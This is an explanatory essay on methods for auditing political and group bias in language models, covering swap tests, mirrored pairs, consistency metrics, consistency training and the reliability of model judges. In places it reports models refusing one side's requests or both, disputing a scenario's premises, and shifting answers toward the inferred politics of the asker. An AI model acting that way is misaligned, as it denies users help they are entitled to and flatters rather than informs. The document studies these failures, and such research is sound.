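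A more serious problem is that models have learned things about the countries that the prompts leave out. The two Qwen models often rejected a scenario's premise, for instance by saying that the events never happened. Qwen3.5-122B did this for only one of the two versions in 22.3 percent of contested pairs, and Qwen3.5-397B did so in 14.2 percent, while no other model exceeded 2.8 percent. Abboud and colleagues suspect that one version fits what the model has learned about the two countries and the reversed version looks false. Two experiments support this. Telling the models to accept the stated facts lowered the contested scores by 1.08 points for Qwen3.5-122B and 0.58 for Qwen3.5-397B. Moving the scenarios to 2023, which the training data cover, raised Qwen3.5-397B's score by 1.19.

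Part of the apparent favouritism is therefore fact-checking that happens to affect one country more. The two users still get unequal help. To fix this, a developer would need to train the model to analyse hypothetical cases without disputing their premises, because removing a preference for one country would not solve the problem.

### When equal treatment is the mistake

In 2025, Angelina Wang and colleagues built benchmarks for situations in which a person's group should change the answer. The benchmarks cover eight scenarios with about 16,000 questions. For some of the questions, the groups should get the same answer, so a model can't score well by always treating groups differently.

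Some of the questions are descriptive, meaning that facts determine the answer. The American military draft applies only to men, so a chatbot that tells an 18-year-old man and an 18-year-old woman the same thing about their obligations passes a swap test but misinforms one of them. Other questions are normative and depend on values. Wang and colleagues suggest that calling Muslims terrorists may do more harm than calling girls terrorists, so a model that rates the two remarks as equally harmful would miss that difference.

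Researchers who tested ten models found that awareness of differences between groups is a separate dimension of fairness, and that existing methods for reducing bias may reduce it. For example, if developers reward a model for ignoring gender in every prompt, it may learn to ignore gender even in questions about the military draft.

An auditor can stay politically neutral when excluding pairs on descriptive grounds, where a documented fact calls for different answers, but not when excluding them on normative grounds. People with opposed politics can look up the law on the draft and will find the same statute. But whether an insult is worse when it matches an existing stereotype is a matter of opinion, and someone who thinks all such insults are equally bad would mark the benchmark's answer wrong.

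### Mirrored pairs

Mirrored pairs are harder to justify than country swaps because auditors have no legal code to consult. Phan and colleagues use 50 pairs of people, policies and ideas that they consider to have "analogous roles" on opposite sides of political debate. The pairs include Obama and Reagan, socialism and capitalism, and gun control and Second Amendment rights. The researchers prompt models to argue for and against each one.

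Obama and Reagan both served two full terms and remain popular with their parties, but their records are quite different. A critic of Reagan can cite the Iran–Contra affair, in which officials secretly sold weapons to Iran and used some of the money to fund rebels in Nicaragua. A critic of Obama can cite civilian deaths from drone strikes, or his promise that people who liked their health insurance could keep it. There is no agreed way to show that these failings are equally serious, so Obama and Reagan resemble Bridget and Claire. If a model writes a more damning essay about one of them, the difference may reflect bias or the presidents' records.

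Those differences matter much less to other features of the response. Iran–Contra doesn't explain why a model would refuse to criticise Obama, or would add three caveats to one essay and none to the other. The two presidents are therefore a good pair for testing whether a model is equally willing to write about both sides, but a poor one for testing whether its criticism is equally severe. Auditors should specify which features of the response each pair is suitable for comparing.

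Auditors could also compare Obama with Republican presidents other than Reagan. George W. Bush also served two full terms, and voters today may be more likely to compare Obama with Trump. If a model is gentler with Obama than with Reagan, Bush and Trump, an explanation based on one Republican's record becomes less plausible. If the difference appears only with Trump, party is probably not the whole explanation.

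Phan and colleagues code Islam as left-wing and Christianity as right-wing, which describes American political coalitions better than it describes either religion. Many Muslims are conservative about family and sexuality, and Christians are a vulnerable minority in Pakistan. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that their topics come from American and Western politics.

Someone could defend a model that criticises Christianity more freely than Islam by pointing out that Muslims are a small minority in the United States and often face hostility, so a sweeping attack on Islam may do more harm. This difference matters under antisubordination, the view that discrimination means practices that keep a disadvantaged group in a lower position, but not under anticlassification, which objects to the different treatment itself.

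An auditor can test whether the defence describes what the model does without choosing between these views. If the model is protecting minorities, it should be about as gentle with Judaism and Hinduism as with Islam when the user is American. It should also become gentler with Christianity when the user asks about Pakistan. A model that is gentle only with Islam must be doing something other than protecting minorities.

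GPT-5.5's answers about the two religions fail a simpler check. When asked to criticise Islam, it gave a rule that covered "any religion", so the same rule should have applied to Christianity. Because the equivalence comes from the model's own response, the developer can't easily object that the auditor chose an unfair pair.

A model that criticises Islam gently does not necessarily favour Muslims in general. Phan and colleagues cite research by Huff and Lucas, who found that language models are quicker to label a hypothetical incident as terrorism when the perpetrator is Muslim than when the perpetrator is Christian. An auditor would find a lean towards Islam using only the request for criticism, but a lean against it using only the terrorism question.

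### Adding context to the comparison

*Auditing Stance Asymmetry in Generative Explanations* (Han, May 2026) makes the search for relevant differences part of the audit. It covers 32 situations involving race, gender, age, nationality and similar characteristics, and presents each in three versions. The plain version changes only the group, for instance by asking about a Black or a white employee whom colleagues repeatedly interrupt in meetings. The structural version replaces the group names with circumstances, for instance by giving one employee a role with less authority and the other a role with the usual amount. The third version restores the group names and adds evidence for or against a particular explanation.

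Han looks at whom a model blames and whose behaviour it excuses. Asked why colleagues might think that a woman in a workplace conflict lacks emotional control, a model answered that stereotypes lead people to misread women's emotions. Asked the same about a man, it answered that he was openly showing anger or raising his voice. Both answers are polite, but the model treats the colleagues as misjudging the woman and blames the man for his own behaviour.

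In 12 of the 32 situations with GPT-5.1, and 11 with GPT-5-mini, a clear gap in the plain version shrank in the structural version. Han takes this as evidence that a plain swap can overstate how robust a difference is. But the structural version still describes unequal circumstances, so if those had caused the original gap, it should have remained. A gap that shrinks when the names are removed may mean that the names themselves triggered a stock explanation, which would be a reason for more concern about bias. The study classes the remaining situations, 20 for GPT-5.1 and 21 for GPT-5-mini, as "stable", but this category includes situations that had little difference to begin with, so these are not counts of confirmed biases.

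The effect of context also depends on the judge's scoring method. On the GPT-5.1 test, the average gap fell from 0.94 in the plain version to 0.53 in the structural one under one method, but rose from 0.66 to 0.94 under a second and from 0.34 to 0.72 under a third. The study is therefore better evidence that context changes the results than of the direction in which it changes them.

The structural descriptions are open to dispute. To write one, Han has to assume that a Black employee's position typically carries less authority than a white colleague's. Han cites published sources for these assumptions but doesn't treat each one as an established fact. Readers who reject an assumption will also reject the comparison based on it, but they can at least find the assumption in the prompt and object to it. In a plain swap, the auditor's view of which circumstances matter stays hidden.

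### Asking people which cases are alike

Auditors could ask a panel to judge which cases are equivalent. Fleisher discusses researchers who ask human arbiters which individuals are similar, or which decisions look fair, and use the answers to build a metric. These researchers hope that people can recognise unfairness even if they can't state a theory of it, and that individual mistakes will average out across a large panel.

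Averaging arbiters' ratings reduces only the errors they make independently. Suppose that 1,000 arbiters rate how similar two cases are on a scale from 0 to 100. Each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 20 points, and every arbiter has the same unconscious bias of 5 points. The random error in the average shrinks to 20/√1000, or about 0.6 points, but the bias remains 5 points however many arbiters take part. Because implicit bias is often shared, Fleisher recommends checking any metric learned from people against group fairness criteria, which can reveal a bias that shows up only in the totals.

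For political pairs, an auditor could recruit equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans and keep only the pairs that most people in each party accept. The panel should decide before it sees any responses, because members who have seen them may reject pairs that make their own side look bad. A balanced panel would offset partisan tilts, but not assumptions that the two parties share, such as the idea that every issue has an American left and right. Both parties would find the audit easier to accept, but it would leave out many of the pairs that people argue about most, and so cover fewer of the cases in which they suspect bias. For example, panellists may readily agree that a joke about a Democratic senator is equivalent to a joke about a Republican senator, but never agree about Islam and Christianity.

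## Deciding which responses count as equal treatment

Suppose an auditor and a developer agree that asking for an essay in favour of gun control is equivalent to asking for one against it. The model is equally willing to write both, and each essay is 500 words long. The first cites six studies and has no caveats. The second cites two studies, includes a moving story about a shopkeeper who defended himself, and ends with a paragraph on the other side's concerns. Readers may disagree about which is more persuasive. Even though the requests are agreed to be equivalent, the auditor still needs a second norm to decide which features of the responses should match.

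### Which features should match

In Poli-Bias, the test that swaps two countries' names, Abboud and colleagues had the judge score five features of each pair from 0 to 3: loaded wording, how serious the harm sounds, depth of argument, the legal standards applied, and who gets the blame. Depth of argument differed most, by 1.18 points on average, but it also differed by 1.00 point in the control pairs and by 0.94 when only the opening line changed. Wording showed the largest gap between contested pairs and controls (0.31 points on average), followed by blame (0.25) and seriousness (0.24). An auditor who compared only depth of argument would see large differences but little sign that the countries mattered. Poli-Bias also adds the five scores together, which assumes that a point of loaded wording is as bad as a point of misplaced blame.

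A model's willingness to help can vary independently of all five. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest total on contested pairs partly because it often refused both versions of a scenario, which counts as equal treatment even though neither user gets help. It refused one version but not the other in 3.8 percent of pairs.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses a different list. Its judge looks for responses that dismiss the user's political view, amplify it, present opinions as the model's own, cover one side when the user didn't ask for that, or refuse without a good reason. OpenAI scores each response separately, so a model that shared its opinions equally freely with liberals and conservatives would score badly but pass a consistency test. OpenAI also wrote questions on each topic in five versions, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative.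 The charged liberal versions reduced its models' objectivity the most, a difference that OpenAI could find only by comparing versions.

Judges can apply different standards even when they have the same instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded Paired Prompts, Anthropic's test of even-handedness. When Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade a sample of 250 prompts, the two models' verdicts differed most for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs that Claude failed, in which one response merely acknowledged that the issue was complex, or both responses were helpful but one made a clearly better case. Llama 4's low score of 66 percent therefore partly reflects Claude's stricter standard for what has to match.

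### Sentiment Consistency and Helpfulness Consistency

Phan and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to specify equal treatment. Their 50 mirrored pairs include Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump, affirmative action and meritocracy, drag shows and beauty pageants, and Whole Foods and Cracker Barrel. They ask a model how good, bad, right or wrong each subject is, in five wordings that range from "Write a paragraph" to "Don't hold back!" This produces 1,000 pairs of responses (50 × 4 × 5).

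The first of their two measures, Sentiment Consistency, concerns rhetoric. A model judge reads both responses in a pair and looks for differences, guided by a list of 38 techniques in seven categories:

| Category | Techniques | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information selection | 5 | Presenting a group's most extreme members as typical |
| Framing and emphasis | 8 | Writing "death tax" instead of "inheritance tax" |
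| Linguistic manipulation | 8 | One politician "evolved", another "flip-flopped" |
| Agency and causality | 7 | "Mistakes were made" instead of "the CEO made mistakes" |
| Sourcing and authority | 5 | "The respected analyst" against "the partisan blogger" |
| Rhetorical deflection | 3 | Answering a criticism by pointing to an opponent's similar fault |
| Epistemic double standards | 2 | Demanding caveats only for one side's claims |

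A pair scores 100 percent if the judge finds no bias, 50 percent if it finds slight bias, and zero if it finds frequent or overt bias. A score of 38 percent could therefore mean that 38 percent of pairs were unbiased and the rest were badly biased, or that 76 percent were slightly biased and the rest were badly biased. The judge also records which side each pair favours, but neither the results tables nor Anthropic's results include this.

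Some of the 38 techniques contain fairness norms of their own. One is preferential treatment, which means weighing identity over merit, for example in hiring or admissions. A supporter of affirmative action, which is one of the topics in the test, would not accept this as a neutral description of bias. Another is false balance, which means giving equal weight to unequal arguments. To apply it, the judge has to decide which arguments are better.

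The second measure, Helpfulness Consistency, has a misleading name, because it measures average helpfulness. The judge scores each response separately as unhelpful, partially helpful or helpful, and Phan and colleagues average the scores. A model that fully helps one side and doesn't help the other scores 50 percent, as does a model that partially helps both. The average rules out a large difference between the sides only when it is close to 0 or 100 percent. GPT-5.5 scores 76.3 percent, which could mean 100 percent for one side and about 53 percent for the other.

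The results confirm that Helpfulness Consistency does not test consistency. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 64.3 percent on it and Grok 4.3 scored 71.5 percent. But when Phan and colleagues ran Anthropic's even-handedness test, which compares the two responses in each pair, Claude scored 90 percent and Grok 53 percent. The sentiment judge would still probably detect a model that helped only one side, so the sentiment measure and Helpfulness Consistency together can distinguish cases that Helpfulness Consistency alone can't. An auditor who wanted a single number could subtract one side's average helpfulness from the other's.

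Phan and colleagues use two measures because a model could score well on either one alone without giving good responses. A model that hedges every answer would look balanced but be useless. Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, comes close to this. It scored 48.6 percent on Sentiment Consistency, higher than any of the current frontier models they tested, but 24.4 percent on Helpfulness Consistency. Phan and colleagues also expect a model that argues uncritically for whatever the prompt requests to score well on helpfulness and badly on sentiment, because each response would be manipulative.

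The second prediction doesn't follow from Phan and colleagues' instructions to the judge, which define an unbiased pair as one with symmetric treatment. Two equally slanted responses meet that definition. When the prompt was "Argue that" a subject is good or bad, Grok 4.1 Fast scored 99.5 percent on helpfulness and 71 percent on sentiment, the highest sentiment score of any model with any wording. In a plain-language summary, the researchers' organisation, the Center for AI Safety, worries about models that produce exaggerated, manipulative arguments for all subjects equally. The worry is reasonable, but the problem with such a model is manipulation, which comparing its responses would not reveal.

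### Training towards the midpoint

Phan and colleagues also developed Political Consistency Training, which uses reinforcement learning to reward a model for better responses. They applied it to Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. From Wikipedia's list of about 1,000 controversial issues, a language model picked roughly 500 with a clear left and right side in American or Western politics. They used these to make 500 prompts for each of two rewards, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge.

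The helpfulness prompts ask how good or bad a policy, movement or person is. The reward ranges from −4 to +2. Gibberish gets −4, a refusal gets −2, and a specific, committed answer that acknowledges strong opposing views gets +2.

The sentiment prompts are open-ended, such as "Tell me about Nancy Pelosi". For each topic, Gemini first writes two anchor texts, one while posing as a left-wing activist who wants to seem neutral and the other as a right-wing activist who wants the same. The judge then places the model's response on a scale from 1 (as slanted as the left anchor) to 5 (as slanted as the right one). It also scores the response for substance. The reward is the product of points for the two scores:

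| | Like the left anchor | Somewhat left | Midway | Somewhat right | Like the right anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No evaluation of the topic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vague conclusion | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Genuine conclusion | 3 | 6 | 12 | 6 | 3 |

Multiplying the two scores gives a balanced but empty answer a combined score of zero. A substantive answer with a mild slant scores higher than a balanced one that ends with "the debate continues".

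The helpfulness reward depends on one response, and the sentiment reward depends on one response and two texts by another model, so neither compares two of the model's own responses. If the trained model becomes more consistent, that is because it was trained toward the same target on every topic. A model trained to be somewhat left of the midpoint on every topic could be just as consistent. Choosing the midpoint is therefore a fairness norm that has to be justified on grounds other than consistency.

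The location of the midpoint also depends on who writes the anchors. Suppose slant on a topic is measured along a line, with zero as the fairest treatment. If the anchors are at −2 and +2, the reward peaks at zero. If the right-wing anchor is more forceful and sits at +4 instead, the reward peaks at +1, although the fairest treatment is still at zero.

Phan and colleagues recognise this danger, and audited four models as possible anchor writers. They checked whether the model refused to write either text in its assigned role, whether either text slanted the wrong way, and whether the two could be told apart. Gemini's anchors were usable for 97.6 percent of topics, but GPT-5.5's for only 44.6 percent, mostly because its left and right versions were too similar. The audit removes unusable anchors but not lopsided ones, since texts at −2 and +4 are easy to tell apart. Phan and colleagues acknowledge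 that the trained model would learn any asymmetry in the anchors as its definition of balance, and that they have not tried anchors written and labelled by people.

Even if the anchors were perfectly symmetrical, it would still be unclear why the midpoint is fair. If one party moves to a more extreme position, the midpoint moves with it. The judge's list of techniques also includes false balance, so when one side has a weaker case, the judge is told both to penalise giving the sides equal weight and to give the highest reward to responses halfway between them. Phan and colleagues say their method targets only the contested gap between the two framings and leaves consensus positions alone. They also concede that the midpoint on an issue is not necessarily the consensus, and suggest that developers could instead aim for the preferences of a representative citizens' assembly.

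Other developers would object to requiring a genuine conclusion. In this training, a model can earn the top reward for ending an answer about Nancy Pelosi with its own verdict on her. The same verdict could score lower with OpenAI's judge for presenting a political opinion as the model's own, and Anthropic wants Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions.

### Results of the training

Phan and colleagues used GPT-5.5 as the judge so that the trained model could not score well just by giving responses that Gemini rates highly. The last column gives results on Anthropic's even-handedness test for the models they tested on it.

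| Model | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% | 82% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% | 98% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% | 90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% | 82% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31.1% | 82.9% | – |
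| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% |

After training on only 1,000 prompts, a small model outscored every frontier model in the comparison. Its helpfulness score was 95.1 percent, so its average helpfulness can differ between the two sides by at most about 10 points, and here the measure implies a fair degree of consistency. The sentiment result is harder to interpret. The judges in training and evaluation were different models but used the same list of 38 techniques, so agreement between them doesn't show that the list is right. The test also lacks reworded controls to measure the noise floor.

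A model's consistency score can depend heavily on how the request is worded. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 71 percent on Sentiment Consistency when the prompt began with "Argue that", but 18 percent when it began with "Tell me how" and asked how good or bad the subject is. An auditor who used only one of these wordings could have ranked Grok as either the most consistent model or one of the least. The trained model's score varied much less, between 52 and 67 percent.

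Phan and colleagues also tried instructions instead of training. Anthropic's system prompt for Claude includes an instruction to end persuasive writing with opposing perspectives. Adding the prompt to Claude Opus 4.7 raised Sentiment Consistency from 39.3 to 50.8 percent but lowered Helpfulness Consistency from 64.3 to 52.4 percent, so the average of the two barely changed. Anthropic considers closing caveats part of good behaviour, while Phan and colleagues' helpfulness judge allows one brief caveat and deducts marks for substantial ones.

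Tests on other material give better evidence that the training changed more than the model's style. The model's score rose from 82 to 98 percent on the even-handedness test, which uses prompts quite unlike those in training. In another test, the model chooses between outcomes that affect different numbers of people, and its choices imply how many members of one group it values as much as one member of another. Before training, its exchange rates between white people and other racial groups typically differed from equality by a factor of 38, and afterwards by a factor of about 3. For political orientations, compared with moderates, the factor fell from 28 to 5. The improvement was smaller for religions (2.6 to 1.9) and public figures (35 to 15).

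In the third test, the model chooses between American policy proposals. Its position moved from −8.1 to −5.0 on an axis where another language model's simulations of their preferences put Joe Biden at −9.4 and Mitt Romney at +9.5. Phan and colleagues had aimed to reduce slanted treatment, not to change the model's opinions, but a reward that peaks midway between a left-wing and a right-wing text would plausibly affect both.

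All of these results come from single responses to single prompts. Phan and colleagues note that a model might learn a user's politics during an unrelated conversation and only then become less helpful, which their method would miss.

### Four verdicts on GPT-5.5

GPT-5.5 scored 90 percent for even-handedness and 38 percent for Sentiment Consistency. In a *Washington Post* test that Schaul reported in June 2026, 80 percent of the model's answers gave only left-leaning arguments. Another 17 percent gave both sides and 3 percent gave only right-leaning arguments, according to Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026). The 3 percent was a single answer, so these percentages are based on about 30 questions.

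| Test | What it measures | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Even-handedness | Share of pairs in which both sides get comparable help | 90% |
| Helpfulness Consistency | Average helpfulness of single responses | 76.3% |
| Sentiment Consistency | Similarity of rhetoric within each pair | 38.0% |
| *Washington Post* | Which side's arguments appear when the user doesn't ask for a side | 80% left only |

All four results can be correct. A model that helps both sides with every request, but with a slightly warmer tone towards the left that a careful reader can always detect, could pass every pair in the even-handedness test and would score 50 percent on Sentiment Consistency. The prompts also differ, since Anthropic's pairs mostly ask for tasks such as essays and stories, while Phan and colleagues ask how good or bad particular people and ideas are. Differences between the subjects, such as Obama and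 Reagan, can therefore also lower the score.

The *Washington Post* test has no mirrored requests, and a model that supports higher taxes on the wealthy when asked for its view may still write equally good essays for and against them. A model can also split its one-sided answers almost evenly between left and right but respond unequally to mirrored requests. Grok 4.3 gave only left-leaning arguments in 40 percent of answers and only right-leaning ones in 33 percent, the most even split of any model whose one-sided answers went both ways. Yet it had the lowest even-handedness score in Phan and colleagues' comparison. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that Grok took an exclusively right-leaning position on trans rights while leaning left on many other issues, so its even split may come from opposite biases on different topics.

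Tests of a model's opinions also give conflicting results. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a Swiss political questionnaire and found the familiar left lean. But when nine leading models voted on 48 real Swiss referenda, they came out near the centre. Two of them voted no on 83 to 94 percent of the proposals, at similar rates for progressive and conservative ones, which looks like caution about change. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) also found a left lean in six models on three questionnaires, but the models shifted right when the person asking was a conservative Republican. Some of the lean in an ordinary audit may therefore reflect the model's guess about who is asking.

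GPT-5.5's 90 percent is the most relevant figure for a user who wants help with an essay, while the 80 percent is more relevant to someone asking a quick question about immigration. Anyone writing a headline that calls the model biased or unbiased has to choose which user's figure to rely on.

### Whether model judges are reliable

All of these verdicts on GPT-5.5 come from model judges, except the *Washington Post*'s. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed on even-handedness with GPT-5 92 percent of the time and with Claude Opus 4.1 94 percent of the time, while human graders in a similar evaluation agreed with each other only 85 percent of the time. Anthropic concludes that models are more consistent than people, which is true. But the raw percentages overstate how well the judges agree, because two judges who each passed 90 percent of pairs at random would still agree 82 percent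 of the time (0.9² + 0.1²).

Agreement among judges also doesn't show that their ratings are valid, because judges can share a mistake. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) chose three model judges whose own answers ranged from left to right among the models tried. The judges agreed closely (kappa between 0.84 and 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). They then rated a left-leaning, a right-leaning and a balanced text on a scale from −100 (right) to +100 (left). The average ratings were +50 for the left-leaning text, −62 for the right-leaning text and +15.5 for the balanced text.

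The judges may have a political lean, or the text may not have been as balanced as Khetan and Khetan thought. The midpoint between the two partisan texts is −6, so by the norm Phan and colleagues used in training, the balanced text was more than 20 points too far left. Perhaps the right-leaning text was more extreme. Even close agreement among the judges can't establish which explanation is correct.

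People also object when a developer's own model grades the developer's products, as Claude does in Paired Prompts and GPT-5 does in OpenAI's test. The grader might favour responses in its own style. It might also have learned its developer's idea of fairness, and so score models that learned the same idea more highly. Crude favouritism doesn't seem to be the main problem in Paired Prompts, since Claude ranked Gemini and Grok slightly above Anthropic's models.

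Phan and colleagues provide data for a better check, because they rescored six frontier models with four judges, each of which was also one of the models under test. The judges scored themselves between 0 and 2 points higher on Sentiment Consistency than expected from each judge's overall strictness and each model's overall performance. Differences between judges were much larger. GPT-5.5 scored 38.0 percent when it judged itself, 41.7 under Claude Opus 4.7, 34.5 under DeepSeek V4 Pro and 26.8 under Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5 ranked third of the six under its own judging and last under Gemini's. Phan and colleagues report that the ranking is the same under every judge, but only their trained model's first place is.

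A second judge helps an auditor decide which results to trust. In Poli-Bias, the second judge, GLM-4.7, was stricter than Claude but ranked the seven models in nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.93). Abboud and colleagues reached the same statistical conclusion with both judges in 19 of 21 comparisons. They recommend relying on comparisons between models and conditions rather than on the verdict for any one pair. They also had each judge read every pair in both orders, because a judge may favour whichever response comes first.

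Auditors can also hide the identities from the judge. When Abboud and colleagues replaced the countries' names, Claude's scores for the amount of unequal treatment hardly changed. Its judgments of which country benefited changed more, as in the fall in Israel's share against Iran. Masking is therefore most useful for checking the direction of a bias. It works less well for mirrored pairs, since a judge can recognise Obama from a description of his health-care law.

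Auditors can also choose judges with different politics. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), an audit of two online encyclopedias, did this. It also reran 100 pairs of articles without the definition of neutrality in the judges' prompt, which is an easy way to find out how much a verdict depends on the auditor's wording.

None of these checks involves a person, although comparing models with people matters most for validity. Abboud and colleagues made that comparison on a small scale. Two annotators scored 50 pairs without seeing the judges' scores. On the randomly chosen half, the annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.81, while Claude's scores agreed with theirs at 0.69 and GLM-4.7's at 0.66. On all 50 pairs, which included some picked because they were likely to cause disagreement, the figures fell to 0.75, 0.50 and 0.33. Model judges seem adequate for typical pairs and much weaker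 on hard ones. RAND similarly warns that existing model judges can depart from expert judgement, particularly in specialised fields, and international law is such a field.

Human judges also need to be blinded to which model wrote a response. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people used language models after reading a web page that described the model accurately, oversold it or undersold it. The descriptions still affected their ratings after they had used the model. Those ratings were of usefulness and intelligence, but a panellist who knows that a response came from Grok may well expect a particular slant and therefore perceive it.

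Human graders may disagree because they have different standards for equal treatment. If one grader cares about equal caveats and another about equal evidence, averaging their scores hides that difference. An auditor with a politically mixed panel can look for such differences by reporting the verdicts of Democrats and Republicans separately, and by asking panellists which feature of the responses decided their verdict.

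## Consistent answers that are factually wrong

A model's responses can mislead readers even if every grader agrees that it treated both sides of a pair equally. The model may have learned a false figure and give it to everyone who asks, so comparing its answers to different users shows no difference. Or it may present two rival claims as equally credible when nearly all the evidence supports one of them.

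### Scatter and shared error

*Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, the introduction to Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's book *Noise*, describes teams of friends at a shooting arcade. One team's shots land close together but well away from the bull's-eye, while another's land all over the target. Someone looking at the back of the target, where the bull's-eye isn't visible, can tell which team's shots are more scattered but not which team aimed better. Similarly, an auditor without the correct answers can tell how consistent a model's answers are but not whether they are right.

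In Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman gives the equation behind the picture: mean squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared. "Bias" here is just the average error, with no suggestion of unfairness, and noise is the standard deviation of the answers. To derive the equation, let y be the truth, aᵢ the answers and ā their average. Each error aᵢ − y is the sum of aᵢ − ā and ā − y. Squaring and averaging gives

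average of (aᵢ − y)² = (ā − y)² + average of (aᵢ − ā)²

The cross term disappears because the answers' deviations from their own average sum to zero. On the right-hand side, the truth y appears only in the first term.

Suppose an auditor asks two models what percentage of a city's voters turned out at the last election, using five wordings of the question:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 58, 59, 60, 61, 62 | 40, 45, 50, 55, 60 |
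| Average answer | 60 | 50 |
| Noise² | 2 | 50 |
| Mean squared error if turnout was 50% | 100 + 2 = 102 | 0 + 50 = 50 |
| Mean squared error if turnout was 60% | 0 + 2 = 2 | 100 + 50 = 150 |

The auditor can calculate the noise without looking up the turnout, and will find Model A far more consistent. But the auditor needs the turnout to judge whether Model A is also more accurate. Measuring the noise floor gives information about only the second term of the equation, and asking the question in a hundred more wordings would not reveal the first.

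Swapping identities doesn't reveal consistent errors either. If a model overstates the cost of every party's tax plan by 20 percent, its answers stay the same when the auditor changes the party's name.

### What contradictions reveal

Auditors can learn more by asking questions whose correct answers are related in a known way. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed this for tasks on which people can't judge a model's answers directly. For example, if Argentina has a 50 percent chance of winning the World Cup, its chance of surviving the group stage must be at least 50 percent. A model that gives a lower figure for the group stage has made at least one mistake, although the check doesn't show which forecast is wrong.

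Fluri and colleagues first tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any human. Rotating or mirroring a board with no pawns does not change who should win. But doing so changed Leela's evaluation by more than 0.25, on a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win), in 0.6 percent of 200,000 such positions. They found up to nine times as many large failures when they used a search algorithm instead of sampling positions at random. A random sample of prompts may similarly miss most of a strong model's contradictions.

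In the forecasting test, the researchers asked GPT-4 for the probability that an event would happen and, separately, for the probability that it would not. The two answers should add up to 100 percent, but in 10.9 percent of cases the total was off by more than 20 points. For the bail test, the researchers took the records of 1,560 defendants from ProPublica's COMPAS data and wrote better and worse versions of each. In 78 cases, GPT-3.5-turbo denied bail to the original defendant but granted it to one with a worse record. People can agree that this is a mistake even if they disagree about bail policy.

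The low failure rate on bail, 5 percent, is weak evidence that the model's decisions were good. Fluri and colleagues suspect that the model was applying simple rules to a handful of facts, which made it mostly consistent but not necessarily right about the law. A model that denied bail to everyone would have passed every check. The researchers warn that finding no contradictions does not show that a model makes no errors.

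Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measured how closely consistency tracks accuracy. They gave forecasting systems ten kinds of consistency check, along with questions whose outcomes were already known. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so a lower score is better. They measured inconsistency as the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the contradictory forecasts. A correlation of 1 between the two measures would mean that ranking forecasters by consistency gave the same order as ranking them by accuracy, without having to wait for the outcomes.

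| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probabilities fit together | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Rewording leaves the forecast unchanged | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The rewording check is the most similar to those in a bias audit, and its results on the news questions barely correlated with accuracy. The correlation was much stronger for the conditional probability check, probably because it is hard to pass without a fairly good understanding of how events depend on one another. Paleka and colleagues attribute some of the correlation to stronger models being both more consistent and more accurate.

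They then tried to improve a forecaster by making it more consistent. A program asked GPT-4o mini several related questions and adjusted its answers to remove contradictions. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks the program used, but not reliably more accurate. Even a forecaster that knows nothing can pass the checks on rewording and opposites by answering 50 percent to every question. Developers who train a model to treat political topics consistently, as Phan and colleagues did, therefore need to test its factual accuracy separately.

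### Errors that models repeat

A model can be wrong without contradicting itself. If it accepts both the claim that 61 is less than 72 and the claim that 61 is greater than 72, it contradicts itself. If it accepts only the second claim, it is wrong about both but still consistent, because it accepts one and rejects the other, as a correct model would.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) prove in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* that verdicts alone can't separate these cases. If a model accepts one of two opposite claims and rejects the other, its verdicts are either both right or both wrong, depending on which claim is true. The verdicts are the same either way, so no statistic calculated from them can show whether they are right.

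They apply this to the common practice of using one model to check another. In their example, two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10 pairs, both models also accept the true claim, so an auditor can tell that they share an error. In the other 4, the models appear to agree on the truth. When Gorbett and colleagues tested open-weight models on three sets of questions, between 8 and 37 percent of the claims that two models both accepted were false, depending on the set, but contradictions could establish an error in only 2 to 11 percent.

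Larger models don't necessarily make fewer errors of this kind. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took questions that a model had answered wrongly and asked each one 15 more times. In larger models, errors that varied between attempts were much rarer, but errors that the model repeated every time were about as common or slightly more common. The researchers also tested a detector that rates an answer as suspicious if the model gives different answers on other attempts. Given a right answer and a wrong one, the detector rated the wrong one as more suspicious 82 to 92 percent of the time when the error varied, but 36 to 54 percent of the time, no better than chance, when the model always repeated the error.

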